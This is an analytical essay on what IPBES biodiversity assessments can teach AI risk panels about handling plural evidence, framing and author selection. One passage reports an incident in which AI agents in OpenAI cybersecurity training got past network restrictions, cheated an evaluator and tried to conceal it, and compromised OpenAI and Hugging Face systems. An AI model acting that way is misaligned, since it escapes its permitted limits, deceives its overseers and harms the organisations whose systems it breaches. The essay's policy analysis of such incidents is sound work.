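# What biodiversity assessments teach an AI risk panel about plural evidence

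## What IPBES is and what an AI risk panel is asked to do

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is an international body that reviews what people know about the state of nature and reports it to governments. About 150 states belong to it. Between its founding in 2012 and early 2026, it published fourteen large reports, called assessments, on subjects from pollinating insects to the decline of nature worldwide. Governments have recently set up expert panels to do much the same for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Both kinds of body must work with plural evidence, meaning evidence that differs in its source, the values behind it or the judgement experts draw from it, so nobody can simply add it up. IPBES has more than a decade of practice at this, and a panel on AI risk might learn from it.

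### How IPBES works

In its guide to producing assessments, IPBES names two models. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The other is the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a one-off review of the world's ecosystems that more than 1,300 experts finished in 2005. Like the IPCC, IPBES has member governments and rounds of review. Its interest in what nature does for people goes back to the Millennium Assessment.

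IPBES authors synthesise and judge existing peer-reviewed papers, reports published outside journals, and Indigenous and local knowledge, which communities have built up over generations of living with a particular environment. An assessment contains no new primary research, though the authors may re-analyse data or models to answer a specific question. Their findings should be useful for policy without telling governments which policy to choose.

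Governments and scientists divide the work. Every member government has a seat in the Plenary, which sets the rules, decides which assessments to commission and approves the results. A Bureau of ten officers handles administration and runs meetings. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel is responsible for the scientific side. Its twenty-five members, five from each UN region, select the authors and oversee methods and peer review. The authors are volunteers from many disciplines and countries who work in chapter teams under two or three co-chairs. Review editors, who are not part of the chapter teams, check that the authors have dealt properly with outside reviewers' comments. In *What science does biodiversity action still need?*, Anne Larigauderie (2026) looks back on twelve years as head of IPBES and describes a community of natural and social scientists, Indigenous and local knowledge experts,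 government representatives and other interested parties.

Tony Oweke formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that a scientific body can lose its credibility if governments are heavily involved, but its findings can become irrelevant to governments if it is completely isolated from them. He says IPBES and the IPCC manage this tension by letting governments help define the questions, comment on drafts and approve summaries, while experts remain in charge of weighing the evidence and writing the reports.

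An IPBES assessment begins when governments and others send in requests, and the Plenary chooses among them. Experts draft a scoping document that sets the questions and outlines the chapters, and the Plenary approves it. Selected authors then draft the chapters, and outside experts review them. The authors revise the chapters, draft a summary for policymakers (a short document of the main findings), and send both to governments and experts for a second review. After another revision, the Plenary agrees on the summary line by line and accepts the chapters without editing them. According to Oweke, an IPBES cycle takes about three years, compared with six or seven for the IPCC.

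The assessments so far, by year of approval, are these:

- 2016: pollinators, pollination and food production; scenarios and models
- 2018: four regional assessments (Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, Europe and Central Asia); land degradation and restoration
- 2019: the Global Assessment
- 2022: the sustainable use of wild species; the diverse values of nature
- 2023: invasive alien species
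- 2024: the links between biodiversity, water, food, health and climate; transformative change
- 2026: business and biodiversity

Some of these, including the ones on values, scenarios and business, are methodological assessments. They examine methods of measurement or modelling, partly so that later authors can use those methods.

### The two AI bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025. The Assembly's founding resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for forty members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. According to the UN Panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men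 in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States objected to the resulting Panel. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported the Trump administration's concern about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, and the administration's refusal to cede authority over AI to international bodies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered that three UN organisations had reviewed the candidates independently. In IPBES, a government with such a complaint could raise it in the Plenary. The UN Panel has no plenary of its own, although its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views there.

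That absence was deliberate. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel so they could give it administrative guidance, while the richer countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators settled for a vague resolution with no procedure for reviewing drafts or making decisions. The Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to work out for themselves the kind of rules that the IPBES Plenary set for its experts. The Panel's findings need no UN approval, but the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference during a review planned for 2027, which makes its future less secure.

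The Panel's task sounds similar to that of IPBES. Under the resolution, the Panel synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, and adds thematic briefs where it thinks them necessary. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Panel had announced an inaugural annual report for July 2026, but the report it released on 1 July was preliminary. That report took about three months' work, with a three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online. The Panel's launch announcement (2026) lists seven domains, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, and human rights, and gives 2027 as the date of the first comprehensive report.

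The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that its mandate is to "document international scientific consensus and disagreements". Those words do not appear in resolution 79/325, which calls for independence, rigour, a mix of disciplines and inclusive participation. Judging by the resolution alone, the duty to record disagreement is the Panel's own reading of its job, though a sensible one. IPBES has written procedures for how authors should express confidence and report competing views, but the Panel's founding document contains no such procedures.

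The resolution explicitly confines the Panel to the non-military domain. The Panel takes this to exclude autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. Misuse by private groups remains within its remit, so the Panel may study whether AI makes it easier for a terrorist cell to build a pathogen, but not whether it does so for an army. This leaves out a large part of the subject for a body concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social collapse or human extinction.

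Since July the Panel has published one thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, and apparently nothing more by early December. The brief concerns an incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the Panel's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, between May and July AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The Panel made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of human control is or when one might happen.

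The other body, which is older and more loosely organized, writes the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the report. It covers general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 and seems to be the latest. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel.

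The report's chair, again Bengio, has final responsibility for the text. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first report only. They give the chair the last word on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording, while national nominees comment on drafts and can have any remaining disagreement noted. Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 edition with a slightly different emphasis, saying that the experts, led by the chair, "collectively had full discretion" over the content. Under either version, a government can advise but cannot block a sentence, whereas in the IPBES Plenary it could.

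The two AI bodies are not independent of each other. Besides Bengio, three members of the UN Panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) are on the author list of the 2026 Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report. If the two bodies agree, a government should give that agreement rather less weight than two independent opinions.

### Three kinds of plurality

Plural evidence covers three different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

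The first difficulty is using plural sources of evidence. A fishing community may have watched a reef for generations, and marine biologists may have surveyed it for ten years. Even if the two agree, their knowledge comes in different forms and has to be checked in different ways, so an author used to journal articles may not know how to use the fishers' account, or may never hear it. An AI panel faces a similar problem, because engineers inside companies and the people on whom AI systems are used know things that others do not. The United Nations University (2025), comparing the UN Panel with the IPCC and similar bodies, recommends that such panels include social science, local knowledge and private-sector insights, provided that they protect their integrity and avoid conflicts of interest.

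Plural values can divide people who agree on all the facts. One person may see a forest chiefly as timber, another as a store of carbon, and another as the place where their ancestors are buried. Further surveys of the forest will not resolve this disagreement, but a panel can make the values explicit and show what follows from each. In AI, two people who accept the same small probability of catastrophe may disagree about whether the expected benefits to medicine justify the risk.

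Plural judgements arise when experts have the same facts, and may want the same things, but still draw different conclusions. The OpenAI incident is a fair example. The UN Panel gives two readings of it in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The more ordinary reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The readings are compatible, and the Panel holds both. But experts who put most weight on the neglected security will expect better engineering to solve much of the problem, while those who put most weight on the training methods will not.

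Sharing the evidence may not close such a gap, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the incident, one expert put the chance that AI systems will eventually escape human control at 1%, and another put it at 30%. Both then agree that the incident was three times as likely in a world where this will happen as in one where it will not. Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's prior odds by three, which moves the first to about 3% and the second to about 56%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same event, but they are further apart in percentage points than before. In practice, the experts would probably also disagree about the factor of three.

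According to the Panel's preliminary report, forecasts of whether AI will raise the productivity of whole economies "diverge significantly" because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and what new tasks will appear. This is one of seven areas in which the Panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

Most of IPBES's experience with plural evidence concerns plural sources and plural values. Its operating principles include working with different knowledge systems, and it changed its vocabulary to do so. The IPBES guide explains that the term "nature's contributions to people" covers both the scientific notion of ecosystem goods and services and the idea of nature's gifts found in Indigenous and local knowledge. Authors can sort these contributions into eighteen general categories or describe them as a particular community understands them. They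 can also record that what benefits people in one culture harms them in another. IPBES has guidance for its authors on values, and it devoted a whole assessment to them in 2022.

IPBES experts have also disagreed in their judgements, for instance about how many species are at risk of extinction, and the guide requires authors to present the range of views along with the level of confidence. But these experts mostly disagree about the size of a decline that nearly all of them accept. AI experts disagree about whether catastrophe is a serious possibility at all, which makes plural judgement the hardest problem for an AI risk panel and the one on which IPBES has least to teach. In practice the kinds of plurality overlap, because a person's view of how probable a disaster is may depend partly on how much they would mind it, or on what they have seen inside a company.

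Any lesson from IPBES for AI rests on an analogy. Both kinds of body synthesise existing work for governments, are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and face plural evidence, so a procedure that served one may serve the other. But the analogy has to be tested separately for each step of an assessment. It is good for recruiting authors, for example, since the UN Panel and IPBES must both find them in every region of the world. It is much weaker for the evidence itself. Ecologists can count a population and compare it with earlier counts, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so experts must argue from laboratory tests, smaller incidents and theory. The Panel adds that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it. An IPBES assessment also takes about three years, which is a UN Panel member's whole term, so the Panel would have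 to shorten IPBES's two outside reviews and approval session considerably to adopt them.

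## Setting the questions when people value different things

Much of what an assessment finds depends on choices made before anyone gathers evidence. The IPBES scoping document sets the questions and chapter outlines. According to the IPBES guide, it usually also sets out any geographic boundaries, the assumptions, methods and key datasets, and practical matters such as cost. The Plenary examines the document paragraph by paragraph and can approve the assessment, approve it but delay the start, ask for more scoping, or refuse. Governments have therefore agreed what the authors will look for, and to a fair extent where they will look, before the authors first meet.

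People who value different things want different questions in the scoping document. On an imagined stretch of mangrove coast, a fisheries ministry wants to know how many tonnes of fish the mangroves support, a conservation biologist wants to know which species would disappear without them, and nearby villagers want to know whether they will be allowed to keep gathering crabs there. If only the ministry's question gets into the document, the villagers' testimony becomes irrelevant, however good it is. Later review does not easily fix this, because a reviewer can show that a chapter misreads a study but has little to work with when nobody planned the chapter.

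### How a framework settles what counts as evidence

IPBES made some of these choices once, for all its assessments, by adopting a conceptual framework. Díaz, Demissew and colleagues (2015), in *The IPBES Conceptual Framework*, describe such a framework as "a concise summary in words or pictures of relationships between people and nature". The IPBES framework is a diagram, with boxes for what assessment authors should study and arrows for the links between them.

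Their example of sea fishing shows how the boxes in the IPBES diagram shape what an assessment covers. People catch about 80 million tonnes of fish a year. A marine biologist working alone might measure only the stocks and the catch. Because the diagram has a box for institutions, an IPBES assessment must also cover fuel subsidies, weak enforcement of fishing rules, and the failure to recognise local peoples' customary rights over their waters, so a study of diesel prices can be evidence about biodiversity. The framework also limits the scope. It counts wind, sunlight and minerals as part of nature, but IPBES does not focus on the benefits people draw from them directly.

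In *Knowing like a global expert organization*, Borie and colleagues compare how IPBES and the IPCC make knowledge. The IPCC never officially adopted a conceptual framework, but many scholars think a diagram of the Earth system published by NASA in 1986 influenced its view of climate change. The diagram maps the geophysical parts of the system, and until fairly recently the IPCC's view largely left out the human side. Researchers simulated the climate first, then estimated the impacts on societies, then considered how societies might respond. Global mean surface temperature became the main index of change. Borie and colleagues suggest this framing may explain why the IPCC gave little room to other kinds of knowledge. That seems plausible, since an Arctic hunter's account of changing sea ice has no obvious place in a global average temperature.

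### One diagram, two vocabularies

IPBES settled on its diagram only after a dispute over the term "ecosystem services", meaning the benefits people gain from ecosystems, such as timber, clean water and crop pollination. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had organised its work around this idea, and a workshop in Paris in October 2012 drafted a similar framework for IPBES. Many scientists who had worked on the Millennium Assessment supported the term, partly for continuity and partly because they thought it made environmental concerns relevant to policymakers. The Bolivian delegation rejected it. According to Borie and colleagues, Bolivia regarded it as a Western, neoliberal idea that could help turn nature into a commodity, and proposed a different framework built around Mother Earth.

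After further talks, including a meeting of 28 experts in Cape Town in August 2013, the Plenary adopted a framework that December in Antalya, Turkey. Three of the framework's six boxes have a neutral headline with two sets of terms underneath, in green for Western science and in blue for other knowledge systems.

| Headline | Green terms | Blue terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Biodiversity and ecosystems | Mother Earth; systems of life |
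| Nature's benefits to people | Ecosystem goods and services | Nature's gifts |
| Good quality of life | Human wellbeing | Harmony with nature; a good life in balance with Mother Earth |

The other three boxes cover the assets people build, the institutions and other indirect causes of change, and the direct causes, such as habitat destruction. These boxes use only one vocabulary. The two sides needed separate words for what nature is and why it matters, but could share an account of what damages it.

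That was useful because it gave authors on different continents the same headings for their findings, so that readers could compare them, and gave both camps a document they could sign. Borie and colleagues interpret the colours as a way of agreeing to disagree. They say each side refused to give up its own term because it found the other side's too political.

The diagram did not resolve the disagreement. Its designers compared it to the Rosetta Stone, but that overstates what it can do. The stone can be used for translation because it carries one text in three scripts, whereas Díaz and colleagues admit that a full alignment between the categories of different knowledge systems is "unattainable". The choice between the green and blue terms has practical consequences, although one ecologist likened it to a choice between names for God, telling Borie's interviewers, "Christians would say God,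 Muslims would say Allah". In the view the Bolivians defended, Mother Earth has rights, while a service is something a buyer can pay for. Some cultures see the clean water that flows from a forested watershed as an entitlement, so they would object to any price on it. The diagram does not help an author assessing that watershed decide whether to estimate a price.

Díaz and colleagues also leave open whether a single measure, such as money, can sum up the value of biodiversity. Their diagram puts intrinsic value inside the box for nature, but no arrow connects it to anything, because they define it as the worth nature has independently of human experience. Authors who follow the arrows will have little reason to discuss it.

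### The quarrel over nature's contributions to people

By 2017 IPBES had replaced "nature's benefits to people" with "nature's contributions to people". *Assessing nature's contributions to people* (Díaz, Pascual and colleagues, *Science*, January 2018) set out the full case for the new term.

Díaz and colleagues objected to how researchers had used the idea of "ecosystem services", though they did not deny its success. Ecologists had worked out how much of each service an ecosystem supplies, economists had put a monetary value on it, and the resulting studies had influenced policy. But most other social scientists, and many local practitioners and Indigenous peoples, found no place in this approach and stayed away. Their absence made the work narrower, and their scepticism grew into active opposition to what looked like putting nature up for sale. Díaz and colleagues argued that an intergovernmental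 body had to avoid this, since its findings need political legitimacy as well as scientific quality.

The new term covers all the contributions, positive and negative, that living nature makes to people's quality of life. Besides the name, two things changed. The Millennium Assessment had put culture in its own category, "cultural services", whereas the new scheme treats culture as part of every category. Food, for example, supplies calories but also has symbolic meaning. Authors can also now report a contribution in a community's own terms, outside the eighteen general categories.

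Some ecosystem-services researchers were furious. In *Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people"* (2018), Leon Braat, editor-in-chief of the journal Ecosystem Services, explained why he would have rejected the article by Díaz and colleagues. He accused them of ignoring earlier work. Of more than 650 papers in his journal between 2012 and 2017, he said, over half dealt with social aspects and dozens with culture. He added that people had long used "nature's contributions to people" as a plain explanation of "ecosystem services", so the supposed advance was an old definition used as a new name. His last and most telling objection was that Díaz and colleagues had offered no evidence for their claim that their approach would produce results more likely to enter policy.

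De Groot, Costanza and colleagues (2018) called the two terms synonyms in a letter with thirty signatories, including Braat. They feared that the change would confuse policymakers and plunge scientists into "semantic paralysis". In *Ecosystem services are inclusive and deliver multiple values*, Maes, Burkhard and Geneletti (2018) pointed to OpenNESS, a European Union project with 37 partners, which social scientists had led. All three had also signed de Groot's letter, so these objections come from one circle of researchers and should not count as independent. But Maes and colleagues were more conciliatory than Braat. They agreed that regional assessments had probably not taken up enough Indigenous knowledge, and thought the new term might help with people for whom "ecosystem services" sounded too much like Western science.

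Díaz and her co-authors answered de Groot within days, in *There is more to Nature's Contributions to People than Ecosystem Services* (2018). They said that ecosystem services are a subset of nature's contributions. If nature's contributions include things that ecosystem services do not, the two terms cannot be synonyms. To prove this, they needed examples of contributions that nobody could reasonably call a service. Harms don't qualify, because ecosystem-services researchers already called those "disservices". Reciprocal duties between people and animals are a better candidate.

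Kenter (2018), in *IPBES*, thought that "services" and "contributions" both failed on this point, and that switching to "contributions" would discard a well-established term while keeping its faults. Both terms describe a one-way flow from nature to people, and so leave out what people do for nature, such as the herding and coppicing on which many species depend. "Contributions" also treats nature as a means to human ends, so he could not see how it made room for rights. He thought it was worse than "services" in one respect. A service implies that somebody wants it, but a company could protect a patch of forest to offset its damage elsewhere and call the result a contribution without asking the people living nearby whether it met their needs. Kenter proposed that IPBES stop using a headline term for what nature provides, put people's values at the centre, and let authors speak of services,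 gifts or rights as the case requires.

Other people wanted both terms. An article of March 2018, *Welcoming different perspectives in IPBES*, used both in its subtitle. In a letter reproduced by PPG Geo, a geography programme in Rio de Janeiro, an ecosystem-services researcher who had also written guidance on values for IPBES was "saddened" by the conflict and considered the approaches "mutually reinforcing". By September 2018 the journal Nature had printed letters from several sides, including one from the chair of IPBES and one from de Groot with two co-signatories, which IPBES's *Correspondence in "Nature" about Ecosystem Services and Nature's Contributions to People* (2018) lists under the words "United by a Common Goal".

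### Whether the new term changed any findings

Díaz and colleagues gave a few examples as evidence in 2018. For the assessment of Europe and Central Asia, holders of local knowledge described how the harm from predators that kill livestock is linked to benefits such as the removal of carcasses. Earlier national assessments had not considered these interactions. Local accounts also gave authors more confidence about contributions on which they had found few publications, such as nature's part in supporting people's identities. These are real gains, but Díaz and colleagues say that most of the accounts fitted fairly easily into the eighteen general categories, so an author using the older vocabulary could probably have recorded them as services and disservices.

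Their other example comes from the assessment of pollinators. Knowledge holders described practices of care, such as looking after the places in forests where pollinators nest, and duties that people owe to pollinators as totems. These did not fit the general categories, but they still affected the main messages that governments approved, which included strengthening traditional governance and land tenure that protect pollinators. This is the best case for the view that ecosystem services leave something out. However, the Plenary approved the assessment in 2016, before IPBES had adopted the term "nature's contributions to people". The assessors learned of these practices by talking to the people who kept them.

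So the change seems to have been mainly in wording. The findings changed because assessors decided to ask more people and were allowed to report answers that fitted no category. Díaz and colleagues argue that equal treatment of knowledge systems matters whatever an assessment finds, and a new term may have made some of those people more willing to take part. But nobody in the quarrel showed that the term increased participation. A direct test would be to give two teams of authors the same material, one with the old vocabulary and one with the new, and compare their chapters.

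### The assessment of values

In July 2022, four years after the quarrel, the Plenary approved an assessment of nature's diverse values. Its summary has authors from both sides, including Unai Pascual, who had argued for the new term in *Science*, and Sander Jacobs, who had signed de Groot's letter against it. The *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) keeps the term "nature's contributions to people" but organises the subject by what people value and why. Kenter had recommended a similar approach, though the summary may not have drawn on his.

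Their typology runs from the general to the particular:

- **Worldviews** are ways of seeing the world and one's place in it. Some put people first and others stress nature's own worth. A third group gives priority to the relationships between people and other beings.
- **Knowledge systems**, such as science or the knowledge of a particular Indigenous people, are bodies of knowledge, practice and belief that belong to a worldview.
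- **Broad values** are life goals and moral principles such as freedom, justice or prosperity.
- **Specific values** are judgements of how important something is in a given situation. An instrumental value belongs to a means to some end, a relational value to a meaningful relationship, and an intrinsic value to a thing in its own right.
- **Indicators** are the measures and descriptions that people use to express importance, in physical units, in money or in social and cultural terms.

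A river can have all three kinds of specific value at once. It has instrumental value because people eat its fish. It may also have relational value because they feel they belong to the place. Someone who thinks the fish should thrive whether or not anybody eats them gives the fish intrinsic value. Losing the river would mean losing all three kinds of value, but compensation for the missing catch would cover only the instrumental loss.

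Pascual and colleagues count more than fifty methods for finding out what people value, and sort them into four families. Nature-based methods measure nature itself, for instance by mapping habitats. Researchers using statement-based methods ask people what matters to them, while those using behaviour-based methods watch what people do and choose. Integrated methods combine several sources. The choice of method affects the answer. Economists who infer values from people's actual choices get fairly reliable information, but often only about one group of people, and they miss many types of value. Asking people is less reliable but works for far more groups and more kinds of value.

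The authors then identified about 79,000 valuation studies, drew a stratified random sample from those published between 2010 and 2020, and reviewed 1,163 in depth. Instrumental values were the most commonly studied of the three kinds, covered in 74% of the reviewed studies, and 77% of the studies kept to a single family of methods. Although 44% reported some involvement of the people affected, this mostly meant supplying data, and only 1% involved them at every step. An author who only summarised this literature would pass its leanings on to governments, probably without noticing. I find this the best argument for having a typology, because authors can use it to check what the literature has left out.

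Fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report that anyone used them in a decision. Some of the others may have influenced decisions without reporting it, since papers often appear before the decisions they concern, but the figure is still low for a field that exists largely to inform policy. In the dispute over names, supporters of "ecosystem services" had defended the term as the practical choice for reaching policymakers, and Díaz and colleagues had promised better uptake from its replacement. Pascual and colleagues found that decision-makers did not take up economic valuations significantly more often than other valuations, which undercuts the first claim and does not support the second.

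Besides describing values, the summary calls for reducing the dominance of those linked to individualism and materialism, and for encouraging "sustainability-aligned" ones. Many readers will agree, but IPBES is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and here it took a side in the kind of dispute it had set out to map. Its Plenary had at least approved the text. The UN Panel on AI has no plenary, so its members alone would have to answer for a similar recommendation.

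### When classifying a dispute closes it

In a 2017 paper that Borie and colleagues quote, the social scientist Jasper Montana argues that typologies help IPBES members reach agreement by giving diverse views a place in a common scheme. But he warns that "there is a politics to typologies" and asks who draws up the categories, who takes part and whom those people represent. The conceptual framework illustrates his concern. Bolivia had objected that talk of services would change how people treat nature, and this objection became an entry in blue type in the diagram. Once a view has its own box, a chair can say that the report covers it without anyone having to answer it.

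People whose views were to be sorted into the categories had similar doubts. In March 2019, members of Indigenous peoples and local communities met authors working on the values assessment at a workshop to discuss it. Cariño, Figueroa and colleagues (2019), in *Report of the first ILK dialogue workshop for the IPBES values assessment*, record that the word "values" was itself awkward. Many of these communities do not separate people from nature, so they do not think of attaching a value to it from outside. They might speak instead of respect, care or belonging. The participants found the draft categories helpful but imperfect, and warned against assigning any community to a single one.

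Pascual and colleagues have a partial reply. They say that their typology may not capture every value, that one person can hold several views of nature at once, and that describing Indigenous practices in Western scientific terms may misrepresent them. More usefully, they distinguish three ways of handling values in a decision. Authors can compare some values directly because they share a measure, as when a cost-benefit analysis of a road puts everything in money. Other values have different measures but are compatible, so authors can lay them side by side, for instance on a map, and see the trade-offs. Values in a third group can't be handled in either of these ways. If a mine would create jobs and destroy a sacred site, there may be no number of jobs that would make up for the loss, and the decision-makers should consider the two in parallel, through respectful discussion with the people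 affected.

This answers Montana's objection in principle, because a category labelled "cannot be compared" keeps a dispute open. But fewer than 1% of the studies that Pascual and colleagues reviewed treated values that way. A typology is useful for finding values that an assessment has missed. It closes a dispute when authors stop at the classification and don't say which decisions would depend on it.

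### Present harms, catastrophic risk and contested words

An AI panel faces a dispute like the one over ecosystem services. Some people want the panel to concentrate on harms AI already causes, such as wrongful refusals of welfare payments, while others want it to concentrate on catastrophic risk. Each side sometimes suspects that the other's priority is a distraction. The two priorities also require different evidence, because present harms can be studied through court records, complaints and testimony, which don't exist for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The two sides disagree partly about facts, especially how likely a catastrophe is, but some disagreement would remain even if they agreed on the probabilities.

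The word "safety" hides differences in what people value. A hospital regulator may mean that a diagnostic tool does not miss tumours, a company may mean that its chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb, and some researchers may mean that no future system escapes human control. The claim "AI safety has improved" could be true in one of these senses and false in another. A panel could use a neutral heading with the several meanings listed under it, as in the IPBES diagram, which would let everyone accept the table of contents. But in its findings, the panel would do better to name the specific harm than to use the word "safety".

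"Loss of control" needs even more care, because whether there are any cases to count depends on how it is defined. If people lose control whenever an AI agent does something its operators have forbidden, then the OpenAI incident on which the UN Panel reported is a case, and the Panel can collect others and look for a trend. If people lose control only when they can no longer stop or correct a system, then the incident is at most a warning, and the evidence has to come mainly from experiments and argument. From the same files, one author could report that loss of control is already happening and another that it has never happened. A panel should therefore publish its definition with its scoping questions, before its authors know which findings the definition will favour.

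The values typology would also help with present harms. If software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the lost money is an instrumental harm. The person may also mind that nobody heard their case, and might mind even if the refusal had been correct. A panel that counted only errors would miss this. The importance of catastrophic risk depends heavily on whether one counts people who are not yet born. Pascual and colleagues found that most valuation studies consider only people alive today, so an AI panel that borrowed methods from these studies would need to check what those methods assume about later generations.

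### Reporting the point at which the ranking changes

Once a panel has named the values at stake, it can show governments what follows from each without choosing among them. In an invented example, a government can afford only one of two measures. Measure X reduces present harm by 40 units and catastrophic risk by 1 unit, while measure Y reduces present harm by 10 units and catastrophic risk by 5. If one unit of catastrophic risk matters as much as *w* units of present harm, X is worth 40 + *w* and Y is worth 10 + 5*w*. The two are equal when *w* = 7.5, so Y ranks first only if a unit of catastrophic risk counts for more than 7.5 units of present harm.

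The panel reports that number and leaves the weight to governments. A minister who puts the weight somewhere between 2 and 5 can choose X without settling on an exact figure, and one who puts it above 20 can choose Y. Both then know that they disagree about the weight. If one measure did better on both counts, the weight would not matter, and the panel should say so first.

The figure of 7.5 means nothing until the panel defines its units. A unit of catastrophic risk might be a reduction of one in ten thousand in the chance of a catastrophe this decade. If the panel halved that unit, X would score 2, Y would score 10, and the switching point would fall to 3.75, although the actual effects of X and Y would be the same. The units of present harm are harder to define, because a score of 40 combines lost income, wrongful arrests and much else. Adding these together requires value judgements,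 which the panel should show.

Disagreement about facts also changes the switching point. If some experts think Y would reduce catastrophic risk by only 2 units, the switching point rises to 30. If they think Y would reduce that risk no more than X would, Y cannot rank first at any weight. A panel whose experts disagree in this way should report a switching point for each view, because an average would hide why they differ.

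The list of options matters as much as the numbers. Add a compromise, measure Z, which reduces present harm by 25 units and catastrophic risk by 4:

| Weight of one unit of catastrophic risk | X | Y | Z | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 30 | 41 | X |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | 65 | Z |
| 20 | 60 | 110 | 105 | Y |

Z ranks first at any weight between 5 and 15, which includes the old switching point. If the scoping document had mentioned only X and Y, governments would have thought they faced a stark choice between the present and the future, when many would have preferred Z.

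Experts who set such weights themselves can expect objections. Borie and colleagues recall the IPCC's second assessment, in which economists put monetary values on deaths that climate change might cause. Their standard methods valued lives in rich countries more highly than lives in poor ones. India and other governments objected, while the economists defended the methods as accepted practice in their field. Michael Grubb, an IPCC lead author, later wrote that the governments were "basically right". He argued that a country may use such a measure to choose among its own projects, but that it should not be used when some countries inflict the damage on others.

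Grubb's point also limits what a panel achieves by letting governments choose the weight. A country that is home to large AI companies might give catastrophic risk a low weight, and people elsewhere would bear part of the risk without a say in the decision. The panel cannot correct this, but it can report who would gain and who would be exposed under each measure. Some people will also refuse the exercise because they think no reduction in future risk could justify, say, mass surveillance now. The panel should print their objection beside the table in their own words, since it would misstate the objection by giving it a number.

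## Choosing authors and handling conflicts of interest

Once the Plenary has approved the questions, the chair of IPBES issues a call for experts that names the disciplines the chapters require. Every candidate needs a nomination from a government or an observer organisation, such as a university or conservation group. Each candidate also sends in a CV and a form declaring any conflicts of interest. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel then picks the co-chairs, the coordinating lead authors who run each chapter, the lead authors who write it, and the review editors.

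According to the IPBES guide, the Expert Panel should choose 80% of these people from government nominations and 20% from organisations' nominations. It should mix natural scientists, social scientists, humanities scholars and experts in Indigenous and local knowledge, represent richer and poorer countries, and aim for gender balance. If gaps remain, the co-chairs and chapter heads can suggest more people, whom a government or organisation nominates after the fact. Lead authors can also enlist contributing authors, who supply text or data for part of a chapter. Contributing authors don't need a nomination and don't normally file a conflict-of-interest form.

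IPBES expects its unpaid lead authors to give 15% of their working time, coordinating lead authors 20% and co-chairs 25 to 30%. A well-funded university can spare that much staff time more easily than a small institute can, so candidates probably come disproportionately from rich employers even before selection begins.

### Who the procedure selects

Timpte, Montana and colleagues (2018), in *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment*, analysed the expert groups that IPBES had listed by December 2015. The UN's Western group of states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, accounted for 34% of the experts, and Eastern Europe for 10%. Ten countries supplied 42% of the experts whom governments had nominated.

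Timpte and colleagues also obtained anonymised data on two calls for experts in 2014, which allow a comparison between the people IPBES could have chosen and those it did choose:

| Group | Share of nominees | Share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Women, first call | 30% | 32% |
| Women, second call | 28% | 39% |
| Natural scientists, second call | 84% | 80% |
| Social scientists, second call | 4% | 4% |

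Timpte and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to the nominations, since the Expert Panel can only choose from the names it gets. That is a fair explanation for gender, where the Expert Panel clearly tried to correct the pool in the second call, but it is less convincing for social science. About 25 (4%) of the 635 nominees in the second call were social scientists, and the Expert Panel chose about six of them. It could have chosen more, unless most of the 25 were unsuitable. It did choose four of the five lawyers. These figures cover only the teams that scoped the regional and land degradation assessments, but a scoping team without social scientists may also forget to ask for them in the chapters.

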